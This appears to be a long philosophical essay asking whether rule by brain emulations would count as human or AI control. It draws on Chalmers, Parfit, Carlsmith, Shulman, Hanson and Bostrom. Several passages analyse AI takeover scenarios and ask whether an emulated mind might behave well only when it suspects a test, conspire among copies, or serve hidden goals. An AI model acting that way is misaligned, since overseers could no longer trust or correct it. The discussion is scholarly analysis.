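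Existing models of even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, reproduce only particular behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues identify four gaps in the data and models. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Few datasets contain both the structure and the activity of the same individual's brain. Most brain maps lack the molecular detail that determines how strongly a synapse acts. Most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Nobody yet knows which of these details an emulation could omit.

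The brain's size is less of an obstacle to emulation than it looks. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) mentions a supercomputer model of the human cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, which ran 600 times slower than a real cerebellum. Computers can therefore already handle something of nearly the right size. But the model was generic, and computers still lack the information that would make it a particular person's brain.

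### Gradual replacement and the surviving original

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three ways the information could be used if it were there. In destructive uploading, a laboratory freezes the brain, slices and scans it, and builds the emulation from the scans. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place, until no biological neurons are left. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner records the brain in enough detail to emulate it, without harming it.

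His argument for survival starts with the gradual case. Dave replaces 1% of his brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly the same job. After a month he is surely still Dave. Write $D_n$ for the person after $n$ months:

1. For every $n$ below 100, $D_{n+1}$ is the same person as $D_n$.
2. If so, $D_{100}$ is the same person as Dave.
3. So $D_{100}$, who has no biological brain left, is Dave.

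Anyone who denies the first premise has to say which month killed Dave. If replacing 1% of his brain at a time seems too large a step, he could replace one neuron at a time, and a critic would then have to say that losing one neuron can kill a person, although we all lose neurons. A critic might instead say that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave fades away over the hundred months. Chalmers finds no good reason to accept this, and points out that it would raise the same worry about the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains. He then shortens the process from years to hours to seconds. If Dave survives each of these versions, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive an instant replacement, which is destructive uploading.

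The argument against survival starts with an upload made from a scan that leaves Dave unharmed. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave has Dave's body, and it seems natural that he should keep Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave. DigiDave is then someone else. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. On this argument, destructive uploading kills Dave and creates a copy.

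Both arguments are valid, and their conclusions contradict each other, so one of them has a false premise. Someone who thinks Dave dies can answer the gradual argument by saying that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one may remain the same ship, while a replica built from scratch is a different one. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is reasonably confident only that people would survive gradual uploading, which he calls the safest method.

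Unfortunately, researchers are developing destructive scanning, the riskier route to uploading. Every whole-brain map so far has come from slicing a dead brain, and nobody has anything like the devices that gradual uploading would need. If people ever rule as emulations, the first of them will probably have been uploaded by destructive scanning, the method that leaves the most doubt about whether the original person survives.

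### Two founders at once

Suppose the founder's scan had left her unharmed. She retires to the coast, and her emulation takes over the firm and eventually the world. Both remember the same childhood, and they quarrel about how to run things. It would be very odd to say that both are the founder, since they would then have to be the same person.

Closest-continuer theories, which Chalmers also discusses, hold that a person survives as whatever later being is most closely related to her. While the retired founder is alive, she is her own closest continuer, so the emulation governing the world is only a copy. When she dies, the emulation may become her closest continuer. Control over the long-run future would then pass into human hands, although nothing about the government had changed. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on such outside facts. This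 dependence is an even bigger problem when the theory is used to decide who rules.

Chalmers thinks the best answer for someone who believes in uploading is to treat the case as a kind of fission. He takes this from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses a person whose brain hemispheres go into two different bodies. Neither resulting person can be identical to the original, because they aren't identical to each other. Yet each has the memories, character and plans that we would normally count as survival, and it would be strange to call the outcome death merely because two people have them. Parfit concludes that psychological continuity matters, rather than identity. This continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, character and intention that link an earlier person to a later one, and unlike identity, it can link one person to two later people.

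On Parfit's view, what matters in the founder's survival is preserved both in the original on the coast and in the emulation in the computer. By that criterion, the emulation's rule counts as the rule of someone who survived, whether or not the original is alive. The criterion doesn't settle which of the two should own the company, and Chalmers admits that the fission reply leaves this uncomfortable. It also doesn't settle how many such rulers one woman could become, which belongs in the discussion of her other copies and their descendants.

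Later discoveries may undermine Parfit's view. The physicist Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, compares personal identity with fatherhood. Before genetics, someone might reasonably have said that being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being treated as one. Then biologists discovered DNA, and many people and legal systems came to care about a fact that earlier societies could not have described. A future theory of consciousness might likewise show that a person can have only one successor, or that no one can continue to exist on a standard computer. Kent doesn't predict such a discovery, and even after DNA many people think the role is what makes someone a parent. But a constitution that gave emulations the standing of the people they came from might one day rest on a disproved theory.

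### What philosophers and practitioners think

The PhilPapers survey of 2009 asked 931 philosophers about a case similar to uploading, a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. Carroll (2009) reports in *Who Are You?* that 337 accepted or leaned towards survival, 290 chose death, and 304 gave some other answer. Chalmers gives a slightly higher figure for survival, 38%, and breaks the answers down by theory of personal identity. Of those who held a psychological view, 67% chose survival and 22% chose death. Of those who thought that we are biological beings, 12% chose survival and 70% chose death.

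The organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with a wider group, and 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers they invited completed it. This time they also asked some respondents directly about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and about a thousand answered.

| Who answered, and about what | Survival (%) | Death (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers in 2009, teletransporter | 36.1 | 31.1 | 32.6 |
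| Philosophers in 2020, teletransporter | 35.2 | 40.1 | 24.8 |
| Philosophers in 2020, uploading | 27.5 | 54.2 | 18.4 |
| Biostasis practitioners in 2025, emulation | 73 | 23 | 5 |

The rise in "death" answers between 2009 and 2020 probably doesn't mean that many people changed their minds. The 2020 figures leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue, and the later survey reached many more departments. When the organisers compared similar departments, the teletransporter answer wasn't among the ten that had moved most. The gap between the answers on teletransport and uploading is more interesting, because a teletransporter's duplicate has a brain like yours, while an emulation keeps only the brain's organisation. Someone who accepts a psychological theory of identity but doubts that software can be conscious could consistently choose survival for teletransport and death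 for uploading.

The last row comes from McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. Biostasis means preserving people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Between April and June 2025, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 46 people who work in the field, and 22 replied. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that an ideal emulation would revive them and continue their experience, and three more leaned that way. Five disagreed to some degree, and one was unsure. On average, the group gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, assuming the technology matured and the preserved bodies lasted until then.

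These hopes come from a small group with a stake in the answer. McKenzie and colleagues recruited them through a biostasis conference and personal contacts, and themselves warn about selection bias. But even among these people, who have devoted careers to revival, nearly a quarter think emulation wouldn't achieve it.

One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone who believed in uploading would be enthusiastic about having survived, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be distressed to learn that it was an emulation. Either way, the emulation would repeat the original's opinion. Chalmers predicts that once people's friends and relatives have been gradually uploaded and say that they feel the same, few will doubt that it works. He may be right about what people will believe, but the friends and relatives would say this whether or not it was true.

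### An emulation that is 95% faithful

All of this assumes a perfect copy, but the first emulations will probably be imperfect. What might an emulation lose if it behaved like the original 95% of the time?

The figure has no agreed meaning. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field lacks standard tests of faithfulness. Taken literally, it could mean that the emulation decides as the founder would have in 95 cases out of 100. If the differences were independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ decisions would be $1 - 0.95^n$, which passes one half at the fourteenth decision, and a ruler makes that many in a morning. But many of these differences would be trivial, and the founder herself might have decided differently on another day.

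The failures would probably cluster in situations that the tests didn't cover, rather than occur independently. No laboratory could have recorded how the founder behaves with absolute power and a hundred times her old speed. A model without working synaptic plasticity, the process by which connections change with experience, might pass for her in an hour's conversation with her family but never learn anything new. One without neuromodulation might know every fact she knew but not care about any of them.

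On the other hand, people survive large changes. The founder at seventy would agree with the founder at thirty on fewer than 95% of decisions, and nobody thinks that she died in between. Parfit's standard for "strong connectedness" requires only that, from one day to the next, a person keeps at least half of the psychological connections that ordinary people keep. An emulation that had 95% of the founder's memories and intentions would easily meet it.

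But the diary program might also agree with its author 95% of the time without having any of her unwritten memories. Psychological theories of identity, as Chalmers describes them, require preserved memories and mental states that cause later ones, so how the emulation comes to act like the founder matters as much as how often it does. Counting synapses doesn't settle whether the founder survives either, because nobody knows how many a person can lose and remain the same person. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners how long after the heart stops it would become impossible to trace 95% of a brain's synapses, and admit that the threshold was arbitrary. They cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, without much effect on the neurons' preference for lines at a particular angle.

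Chalmers thinks that a superintelligence might rebuild something close to a working copy of a dead person from brain scans, video, writings and the testimony of friends, and that anyone who accepts uploading from a scan as survival has grounds to accept this too. Scans and video hold far more information about a person than a diary does, but the superintelligence would have to guess at whatever the records left out. If it then made the copy head of state, much of the ruler's mind would be the work of an AI system.

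### Rulers who may not be conscious

An emulation might behave exactly as the founder did and still feel nothing. Turchin and Denkenberger's worry about philosophical zombies applies to everyone who uploads, but it is especially important when the upload is in charge.

Chalmers thinks the worry is mistaken, and he argues from gradual replacement. As circuits replace Dave's neurons, his consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single tiny component would have ended it. If it faded, Dave would at some stage be losing, say, his sense of colour while behaving as usual and apparently believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that consciousness most likely remains throughout, and that a full upload has it too.

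The argument works only if the replacements do exactly what the originals did and a computer can imitate everything relevant about a neuron. An emulation that was 95% faithful would not meet the first condition. Biological theorists also reject Chalmers's conclusion, since they hold that only living things can be conscious. Of those who answered a 2020 PhilPapers survey question about which groups have at least some conscious members, 39% included future AI systems and 27% ruled them out.

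An unconscious emulation could rule, since control in Chin and colleagues' sense doesn't depend on proof of consciousness, but it would not be a human survivor. Chalmers says that if all that is left of him is an upload with no capacity for consciousness, then arguably he doesn't exist at all. A founder who left only such an emulation would be dead, and a machine would be pursuing her plans. Whether her emulation's government counted as a human takeover or an AI takeover would therefore depend on which theory of consciousness is true, and no one could find that out by inspecting the government.

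Whether a ruler survives uploading probably matters little to people who fear domination, because the laws and police would be the same either way. It matters a great deal to people who hope that human beings will enjoy the future and not merely leave it to successors, especially if everyone else has uploaded too.

### Emma, the emulation from a laboratory

Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation that, unlike the founder, did not begin as a particular person. In their story, set in 2080, governments have banned more powerful AI of the older kind after a series of disasters, and a company called OpenMind is trying to build a human brain emulation. It scans thousands of high-performing volunteers and sets many of the model's parameters to their averages. The result, Emma, is at first too incoherent to have beliefs. Engineers adjust her by trial and error, for the equivalent of millions of years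 of brain activity, until she can think clearly.

Then OpenMind makes her safe. It puts her in virtual worlds where she believes she has escaped and could copy herself or destroy her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, changes her parameters and tests her again. It trains some thoughts out of her by linking them to fear and stress. It gives her a strong aversion to copying herself and to reflecting on her own values. When the company sells her, she holds the values it wanted and feels they are her own.

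Bradley and Saad use the story to argue that making such a being safe could easily wrong her, and they list ten ways, including deception, brainwashing and confinement. They are concerned with how people might treat emulations, not with emulations in government. If copies of Emma did come to run the world, none of the volunteers would have survived as her, because she is a composite of them. People would also have to ask about her what they ask about any powerful AI system: whether she behaves well only when she suspects a test, whether her copies might conspire, and whose goals she is really pursuing. The human design of her brain would not answer any of these questions. In the story, the public takes comfort from humanity's mostly decent record of teaching human values to human brains, but that record offers little reassurance about a brain that has spent millions of years in a laboratory.

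The founder's emulation looks different because it comes from one person, but it would need adjustment too. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, recordings alone often don't determine a model's parameters, so engineers would have to choose among settings that fit the data equally well, and somebody would have to decide when the result was the founder. Suppose her board had always disliked her habit of sacking directors, and the engineers recorded that habit as an error and corrected it. The emulation would still feel that she was entirely herself. If choosing goals is half of control, as Chin and colleagues' definition implies, the board would have taken some of her control without her knowing.

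An upload could keep nearly all of a person's memories and still rule on behalf of the company that made it. Anyone who used the person's survival as the test of human control would need to know what the company did to the upload between the scan and the launch, and the company would probably treat that as a trade secret.

### Generations and immortal dictators

Even if uploading preserved a person perfectly, personal survival might be the wrong test of human control. Everyone who held power in 1800 has died, but nobody thinks humans lost control of the world as a result. If human control required people now living to survive, it would end within about 150 years unless medicine advanced greatly, however well our descendants governed.

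The criterion avoids that result by counting later humans, but it then needs a separate definition of "human". A president who is born in 2100 and never uploaded passes because she is a human being who has remained herself. Any ruler remains herself until something threatens to end her, so what distinguishes the president is that she is human, which has to be defined by something other than survival, such as species or descent. A theory of survival can help us judge whether a human still exists after an upload, but it doesn't explain what made her human to begin with.

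Personal survival has more to do with existing than with ruling. Sauchelli argues that people care about humanity's future partly because it is their own, which gives them a reason to want to be there. Billions of people could survive as contented uploads on computers that an AI system owned and governed. They would have what Parfit thinks matters in survival, but no control over the long-run future.

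At the other extreme, one survivor is enough to satisfy the criterion. Suppose a general uses AI systems to seize power, uploads himself one neuron at a time while staying conscious throughout, as Chalmers would advise, and still rules a thousand years later. On Chalmers's view, he could be the same person even if he had become far cleverer and had a different mental architecture, provided the changes were gradual and each stage connected psychologically with the one before. His rule would count as human control on the survival criterion. It would also be a human takeover, and a worse one than any in history, because every earlier dictator has died, and the replacement of one generation by the next has protected everyone else.

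In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose how to choose the first person to upload. They expect the first emulation to become superintelligent, and compare the choice to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. Since they assume that an emulation starts with its donor's exact personality and values, they want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who cares about other people's welfare and has little interest in power. They would bar the researchers and their families, and they advise against a popular election. But they also think it very likely that a being that cannot die will eventually turn against its creators. If so, careful selection would only delay the danger, because even the kindest volunteer could survive the upload and still become a tyrant.

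## Descent from human minds and populations of copies

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, put a scenario to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which society grants AI systems legal rights and most people come to regard them as persons. The AIs are conscious and extremely competent, nobody owns them, and most of them have strange, alien goals. Over time they lawfully gain the great majority of wealth, political power and social status. Humans continue to live well, and many upload, expand their minds and stop describing themselves as human. Barnett asked whether this was an AI takeover and whether humans had lost their power.

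Carlsmith replied that the answer depended partly on how much power the uploads had, regardless of what they called themselves. He defined an AI takeover as any scenario in which AI systems that do not directly descend from human minds end up with most of the power or resources, and he excluded brain emulations from those systems.

This descent criterion is easier to meet than personal survival. If the scan killed the founder and her emulation is only a copy, no present person rules, but the ruler's mind still comes from a human mind.

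### Shares of power

If unmodified people held 10% of the world's power, emulations 30% and AI not derived from humans 60%, this would be an AI takeover on Carlsmith's definition. If emulations held 50% and the other AI systems 40%, it would not be, although unmodified people hold 10% in both cases.

| Unmodified people | Emulations | Non-human-derived AI | AI takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 60% | Yes |
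| 10% | 30% | 60% | Yes |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | No |
| 0% | 51% | 49% | No |

The definition in effect adds together the power held by unmodified people and emulations, and counts a takeover when their combined share is below half. Uploading alone therefore never changes the result. If people hold 40% of power and those holding 30% upload, the AI systems still hold 60%. Copying can change the result, because emulations that multiply and prosper may win power from the AI systems. Unmodified people could even lose all their power without an AI takeover, as long as emulations held at least half.

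An unmodified woman with a small pension might wonder why she should care whether the majority ruling her descends from human brains. Carlsmith's definition of an AI takeover doesn't imply that a takeover would be bad. He called a takeover bad if the AIs seized power by breaking cooperative norms, such as through crime or violence, or if the future ended up very low in value. Barnett's law-abiding AIs wouldn't break those norms, so whether their takeover was bad would depend on the value of the future their alien goals produced.

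Barnett's questions pushed Carlsmith towards concentrating on uncooperative takeovers, and his later work goes further in that direction. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he defines loss of control as a situation in which "rogue" AI systems, which seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, become the dominant actors on the planet. By this definition, people don't lose control if they hand power to AI systems voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion, and the systems never go rogue. The world with 60% in the hands of AI systems could therefore be a takeover on his first definition but not a loss of control on his second.

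### Language models and other doubtful descendants

"Directly descended" is clear enough for a careful scan of one brain but less clear for a language model, a program whose makers adjust billions of parameters until it is good at predicting how passages of human writing continue. The model is descended from human minds in a sense, because people composed every sentence it learns from.

Carlsmith counts high-fidelity emulations as humans because they inherit human motivations and ways of thinking by default, which makes them similar to people in many of the respects that matter for safety. He adds that people would have to trust them by different standards as their abilities grew. A language model learns from the writing of honest and dishonest people, so the text doesn't determine which motives it will act on. Its developers influence that in later training by rewarding some kinds of answer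 and discouraging others. It may learn a great deal about human motives without having those of any particular human. Carlsmith gives Claude, a language model, as an example of the sort of AI he has in mind. If language models did count as descendants of human minds, nearly all of today's leading AI systems would be classed with humans, and an AI takeover would be almost impossible by definition.

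A model that imitates one person is harder to classify. Suppose the founder's company, instead of scanning her, further trains a language model on forty years of her emails, speeches and recorded meetings, until her own directors can't tell its memos from hers. Like the diary program, the model simulates her without reproducing the causes of her behaviour. If she told her staff that she cared about them and privately didn't, the model would learn the motive she professed. In situations her records don't cover, it would rely on what the general model had learned from other people. By Carlsmith's reasoning it inherits an edited selection of her motives, and it seems best to class it as non-human-derived AI, even if the imitation is very accurate.

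Emma, the composite from the laboratory, is the opposite case. She meets any literal test of descent, but the reason for having one doesn't apply to her because her makers rewrote what she wants. Carlsmith's reason concerns what an emulation is like "by default", when nobody has tampered with it.

Economists also disagree about who *our* descendants are. Robin Hanson, whose book is the most detailed account of what a society of emulations might be like, calls emulations the reader's descendants. In a 2016 critique for Econlib, Bryan Caplan objected that he and almost everyone else would use the word for biological humans. In Hanson's future, both lineages exist at once, and biological humans still have children. Few parents who imagine their descendants running the world are thinking of copies of other people.

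### From one good worker to a superorganism

An emulation's motives at launch are only a starting point. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that economic competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members willingly die for the group's aims. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because each step towards it looks like ordinary business.

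Biological parents can have about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. An emulation can be copied, and each copy is immediately an adult with all the original's skills. If the original is a good negotiator, her company can have ten thousand good negotiators the same day.

Copying then drives down wages. As long as a skilled emulation can earn more than the rent on its computer, somebody profits by making another copy. More copies compete for the same work, which lowers wages, and for the same computers, which raises rents, until the wage just covers the rent. At that point, a small advantage in productivity determines which emulations can run. If a computer rents for 100 a day and an ordinary emulation produces work worth 100, a lineage that produces 110 can outbid it for the computer.

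A minimum wage might prevent this within one country. But Hanson told Gizmodo that such a law would put the country at a disadvantage against others, and that employers would try to evade it with hidden copies of themselves, so only draconian enforcement might work. Shulman makes a similar point about regulation generally. If economies double in size every few weeks, a country that allows the more productive arrangement could soon have most of the world's economic and military power.

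Employers can gain an advantage by saving emulations at their most productive, since people's productivity varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An employer can save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment at which it worked best. Suppose the founder's best moment is 9.40 on a Tuesday morning, after a good night's sleep. For each short task, the company starts a copy from that moment, lets it do the job and deletes it. If the task needs background knowledge, one copy learns the material and the company saves its state as the starting point for further copies. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so.

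The gain depends on deleting copies. Staffing a thousand desks around the clock with copies that each last an hour would use up 24,000 copies a day, or nearly nine million a year. Training would use up more copies. A company could try different teaching methods on a million copies, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the subject impaired or mentally ill, so experimenters would need to delete the failures and reuse the computers.

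An emulation that cares mainly about itself would prefer to escape deletion, and the market selects emulations that don't mind it. Shulman lists several outlooks people already hold that could make deletion acceptable. People who agree with Parfit that continuity matters more than identity might think that being deleted while another copy from last night carries on is no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. A soldier who would die once for her country might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Even a selfish person has a reason to raise selfless copies. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will get more of what she wants if they also care equally about each other, so she would want to instill that beforehand.

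Shulman also cites the philosophers' answers about the teletransporter, but he notes that the question concerned only a person's later self. A copy facing deletion has to see a sibling copy's survival as its own, which is harder. But employers need only a few people who accept this and are also good at their jobs.

The same techniques also produce loyal officials. The company can put copies of a saved state through staged temptations and inspect their software while they choose. Once it trusts that saved state, it can run a billion copies as soldiers, clerks and police, and replace each one with a fresh copy before experience changes its mind. There could be one officer for every other resident. Shulman says such a force could enforce a liberal constitution or an appalling and permanent tyranny.

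These rulers might approach war very differently from the people they came from. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its enemy completely by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own inhabitants. That catastrophe deters ordinary people from attacking. A superorganism that lost 90% of its members would rebuild the hardware with what it captured and refill it with copies, much as it replaces members every day.

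### How far Hanson's objections reach

Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He doubts that the benefits of sharing values on the scale Shulman imagines outweigh the drawbacks, though he doesn't deny that copies could share values or that coordination is valuable.

Hanson observes that in biology and in human organisations, values agree closely within one brain, a family or a small team, and much less across a species or a nation. A large mind's values may be mixed up with the rest of the mind rather than stored in a small file that can be kept identical everywhere. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may then come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences may take a lot of work. Even minds that agree perfectly about their aims can coordinate poorly. Hanson concludes that organisations of emulations would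 be at most somewhat larger than ours.

The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because every family and nation in it had to produce agreement among people who began with different minds. Copies begin in agreement and only have to maintain it, which takes little effort if they last an hour. Hanson's objection is serious for copies that live for years and learn from their work. He conceded part of the point in an addendum, where he wrote that copies of one intensively trained worker would find it easier to coordinate on values, though he saw no reason for this to extend to much larger scales.

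Hanson's complaint about innovation is that if a single central emulation sends out only short-lived copies, what they learn is lost, since there may be no easy way to merge their minds. The template that is best on average may also be worse than a specialist at every particular job. This seems right about research, medicine or sales. A superorganism could keep a thousand specialist templates from the same person, but the templates would then drift apart, and the problem Hanson describes would return. But a border patrol or a riot squad needs little innovation, and a ruler who wants control over the long-run future needs uniform loyalty from the police and the army far more than from the sales department. A superorganism could therefore control the weapons even if the economy were as varied as Hanson expects.

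He also argues that older institutions could achieve most of the gains at lower cost. Before a copy is made, emulations can agree on how many resources it will get and that its life will end when it can no longer pay. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little, and societies dealt with that through property rights, contracts and trade, without a hive mind. Emulations would need these institutions anyway to protect themselves from copies of other people, so applying them among copies of one person would add little cost.

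For most commerce this is probably the better account. But Shulman's argument is about what superorganisms could do where the law doesn't reach, and contracts need a court and somebody to enforce its judgments. Between two hostile governments there may be no court, and within a country the judges and bailiffs might be emulations themselves. Hanson's arrangement would also make the population less representative of humanity, because he expects some selection for people who peacefully agree to stop existing when the rent is due, though much less selection than a superorganism would need.

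Another of his objections is harder to judge. He argues that evolution has long selected for people who are loyal to their teams, so making them more loyal may weaken something else, perhaps mental agility. That is plausible for the minds we have now. Nobody knows whether it would still be true after experimenters had tested a few million altered copies, and nobody can find out until such copies exist.

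### Life in Hanson's emulation economy

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) assumes that emulations are cheap to make and markets lightly regulated, and applies standard results from economics, physics and other sciences to forecast how emulations would live. Once companies have scanned about a thousand people who compete for jobs, and found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages fall to no more than about four times the cost of the hardware. Most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. Most emulations are temporary copies that finish a short task and end, and they think of their end as something they choose not to remember. They often work twelve hours of each subjective day. They live in a few dense, hot cities, but spend their time in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger or illness.

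Hanson thinks emulations would still be like us, with changes of emphasis. They would fall in love, tell stories and go to religious services. Because they would be poor, they would value honour, order, hierarchy and work more than rich people do now, and leisure and variety less. They may lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but he thinks it unlikely that they would completely lose any large human capacity, because brains are too complicated to redesign beyond a limited set of adjustments. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that emulations inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans.

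Caplan thinks Hanson has missed the consequences of his own selection process. If employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people, they will pick the most robot-like: humble workaholics with little personal life, content to serve. On Econlib, he also concludes that such emulations would be heavily selected for docility and so would pose no serious threat to mankind. That last step is doubtful, because a docile worker obeys whoever gives the orders, and a billion docile soldiers would be ideal for someone who wanted to seize power. Their obedience protects unmodified people only if the orders come from unmodified people or from someone who respects them.

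In Hanson's forecast, unmodified people can't earn wages, but they own property at the start and live like retirees on their investments. Their total wealth rises fast while their share of the world's wealth falls. Suppose the economy doubles every month, as Hanson assumes, while people spend enough of their returns that their holdings double only eleven times in a year. After a year they are about two thousand times richer, and their share has halved.

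Caplan would count unmodified humans as in charge for as long as their share of assets stays large. He says that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets, nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ran a company. This makes the table of power shares hard to fill in, because in the same world unmodified people could hold 90% of power measured by ownership and almost none measured by day-to-day command. Replying to a reader in the comments on Caplan's post, Hanson asked how much control stockholders really have over public companies today. Owners can set a firm's goals only if they can tell whether its managers are pursuing them, and retired humans would be trying to supervise managers who think a thousand times faster than they do.

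They could also lose their property altogether. Hanson hopes that emulations would leave it alone because they would depend on the same legal and financial systems, and because an emulation that retired would be vulnerable in similar ways. Caplan replies that emulations live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he reckons the chance per human year at about 40%. That figure implies about a hundred generations:

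$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

At the same rate, the chance would pass 90% within five years. But emulations may not have generations in his sense. They don't age biologically, and an employer can keep restarting workers from a state saved long ago, so a new risk needn't arise every thirty subjective years. The calculation still shows that institutions that are very safe by human standards might not be safe enough at that speed.

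The forecast also depends on timing. Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so emulated labour will be in demand for a substantial period. In late 2026 the order looks reversed, since AI systems already do a good deal of office work and nobody has convincingly emulated a fly. Late emulations would have to compete with non-human-derived AI from the start, without the head start that makes the thousand clans rich in Hanson's forecast. A world in which AI systems hold 60% of power is then easier to imagine than one in which emulations hold half.

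### When competition removes the person

Hanson expects the stages he describes to last a year or two of calendar time. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines what could happen if competition continues after that. Engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload then stops doing its own arithmetic, because it can buy time on a better arithmetic module. Soon it also hires a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are gradually displaced by less sentimental competitors. The result may be a rich, intricate and technically brilliant society with no conscious beings left in it, and therefore nobody whose welfare matters.

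He gives a milder version in which the workers stay conscious but spend all their time on drab, repetitive tasks to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. Humour, friendship, sport and music disappear, since they no longer help anyone survive.

Bostrom doubts that traits such as humour would persist among uploads as ways of showing off, as peacocks' tails have. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Employers could have an auditor inspect a mind directly, which would be cheaper than judging it by its humour. Some displays, such as gang violence, are also worthless in themselves.

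Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this is likely. He wants to weaken the assumption that evolution leads somewhere good, and he grants that the most efficient modules might fit together only in bundles of about human size. He and Hanson disagree mainly about whether anyone can usefully take a mind apart. There is no evidence yet on that question. Hanson could be right while people can copy minds without understanding them, and Bostrom could be right once somebody understands them.

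Bostrom's first scenario is a hard case for the descent criterion. Each step modifies a mind that came from a human brain, so the empty society at the end descends from human minds just as the founder's first copy did. Taken literally, Carlsmith's definition of an AI takeover might not cover that society's rule.

Bostrom describes two ways that conscious beings who do things for their own sake could lose the competition. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive without declining in number while their share of population and wealth shrinks towards nothing. Hanson foresees something close to the second outcome for unmodified people and regards it as comfortable. Bostrom would still call it a disaster, because the resources that went to their competitors could have supported more worthwhile lives.

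The only lasting remedy he sees is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds, while a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals. Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to build. Two distrustful governments could send joint teams of copies, some from each side, to inspect everybody for breaches of a treaty, then return the inspectors to their saved states so that they took no secrets home. He thinks superorganisms lower the risk of endless competition but raise the risk of a single ruler with objectionable values.

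### When ancestry is enough

Descent from a human is good evidence of human motives when the emulation is faithful and nobody has changed it since, as with the founder's first copy. Carlsmith's reason then applies in full, and the emulation's wants are about as human as those of the person who was scanned.

Selection and editing weaken the evidence from human descent in different ways. Employers who copy only docile workaholics haven't altered any mind. Each copy wants what some actual person wanted, so each is human by the standard that made emulations count, but together they don't represent humanity. Engineers who breed a template through a hundred rounds of altered copies have changed what the minds want. The human ancestor then explains less and less about the result, and people would have to examine it as they would any other AI. It is hard to say where the change happened, as it was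 with enhanced families and the species boundary, but here the records would exist because someone saved every state.

So ancestry alone is enough for human standing only near the start of a lineage. A constitution that gave emulations this standing because of their ancestry would need to require periodic reviews of what had happened to them since.

### A billion copies of one person

If copies of the founder hold all of the 50% of power that emulations have in the table, no AI takeover has happened on Carlsmith's definition. Whether a human takeover has happened depends on whether a billion copies count as a small group.

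Counting ancestors or counting minds doesn't settle the question. If we counted ancestors, Hanson's whole economy would look like rule by a thousand people, even if their copies had never conspired. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes Hanson's clans of copies as possibly billions or even trillions strong, and Hanson expects the clans to compete with one another. Counting minds would let a dictator avoid being called one by copying herself.

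What people fear in a human takeover is that one will, or a few, settles everything without anybody able to refuse. Statisticians have a formula, developed for surveys that question several people from one household, that gives a rough idea of how much independent judgement a group of similar people contains:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of copies, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between any two copies' decisions, beyond the agreement expected between strangers. If $\rho$ is 0.5, a billion copies count as about two independent people. If it is 0.01, they count as about a hundred. For large $n$ the result is close to $1/\rho$, so further copying adds almost nothing unless the copies diverge.

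Hanson gives some reasons to expect copies to diverge. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) he predicted that emulations would base their identity less on individual personality and more on their team. In *The Age of Em* he expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities. A copy who has run a port for sixty subjective years may side with her dockers against a copy who has spent those years in the treasury. If the founder's copies have lived such different lives, and can outvote, sue and sack one another, they resemble a large aristocratic family more than a tyrant. Most people would still consider a family with half the world's power a small group, but its members can check one another.

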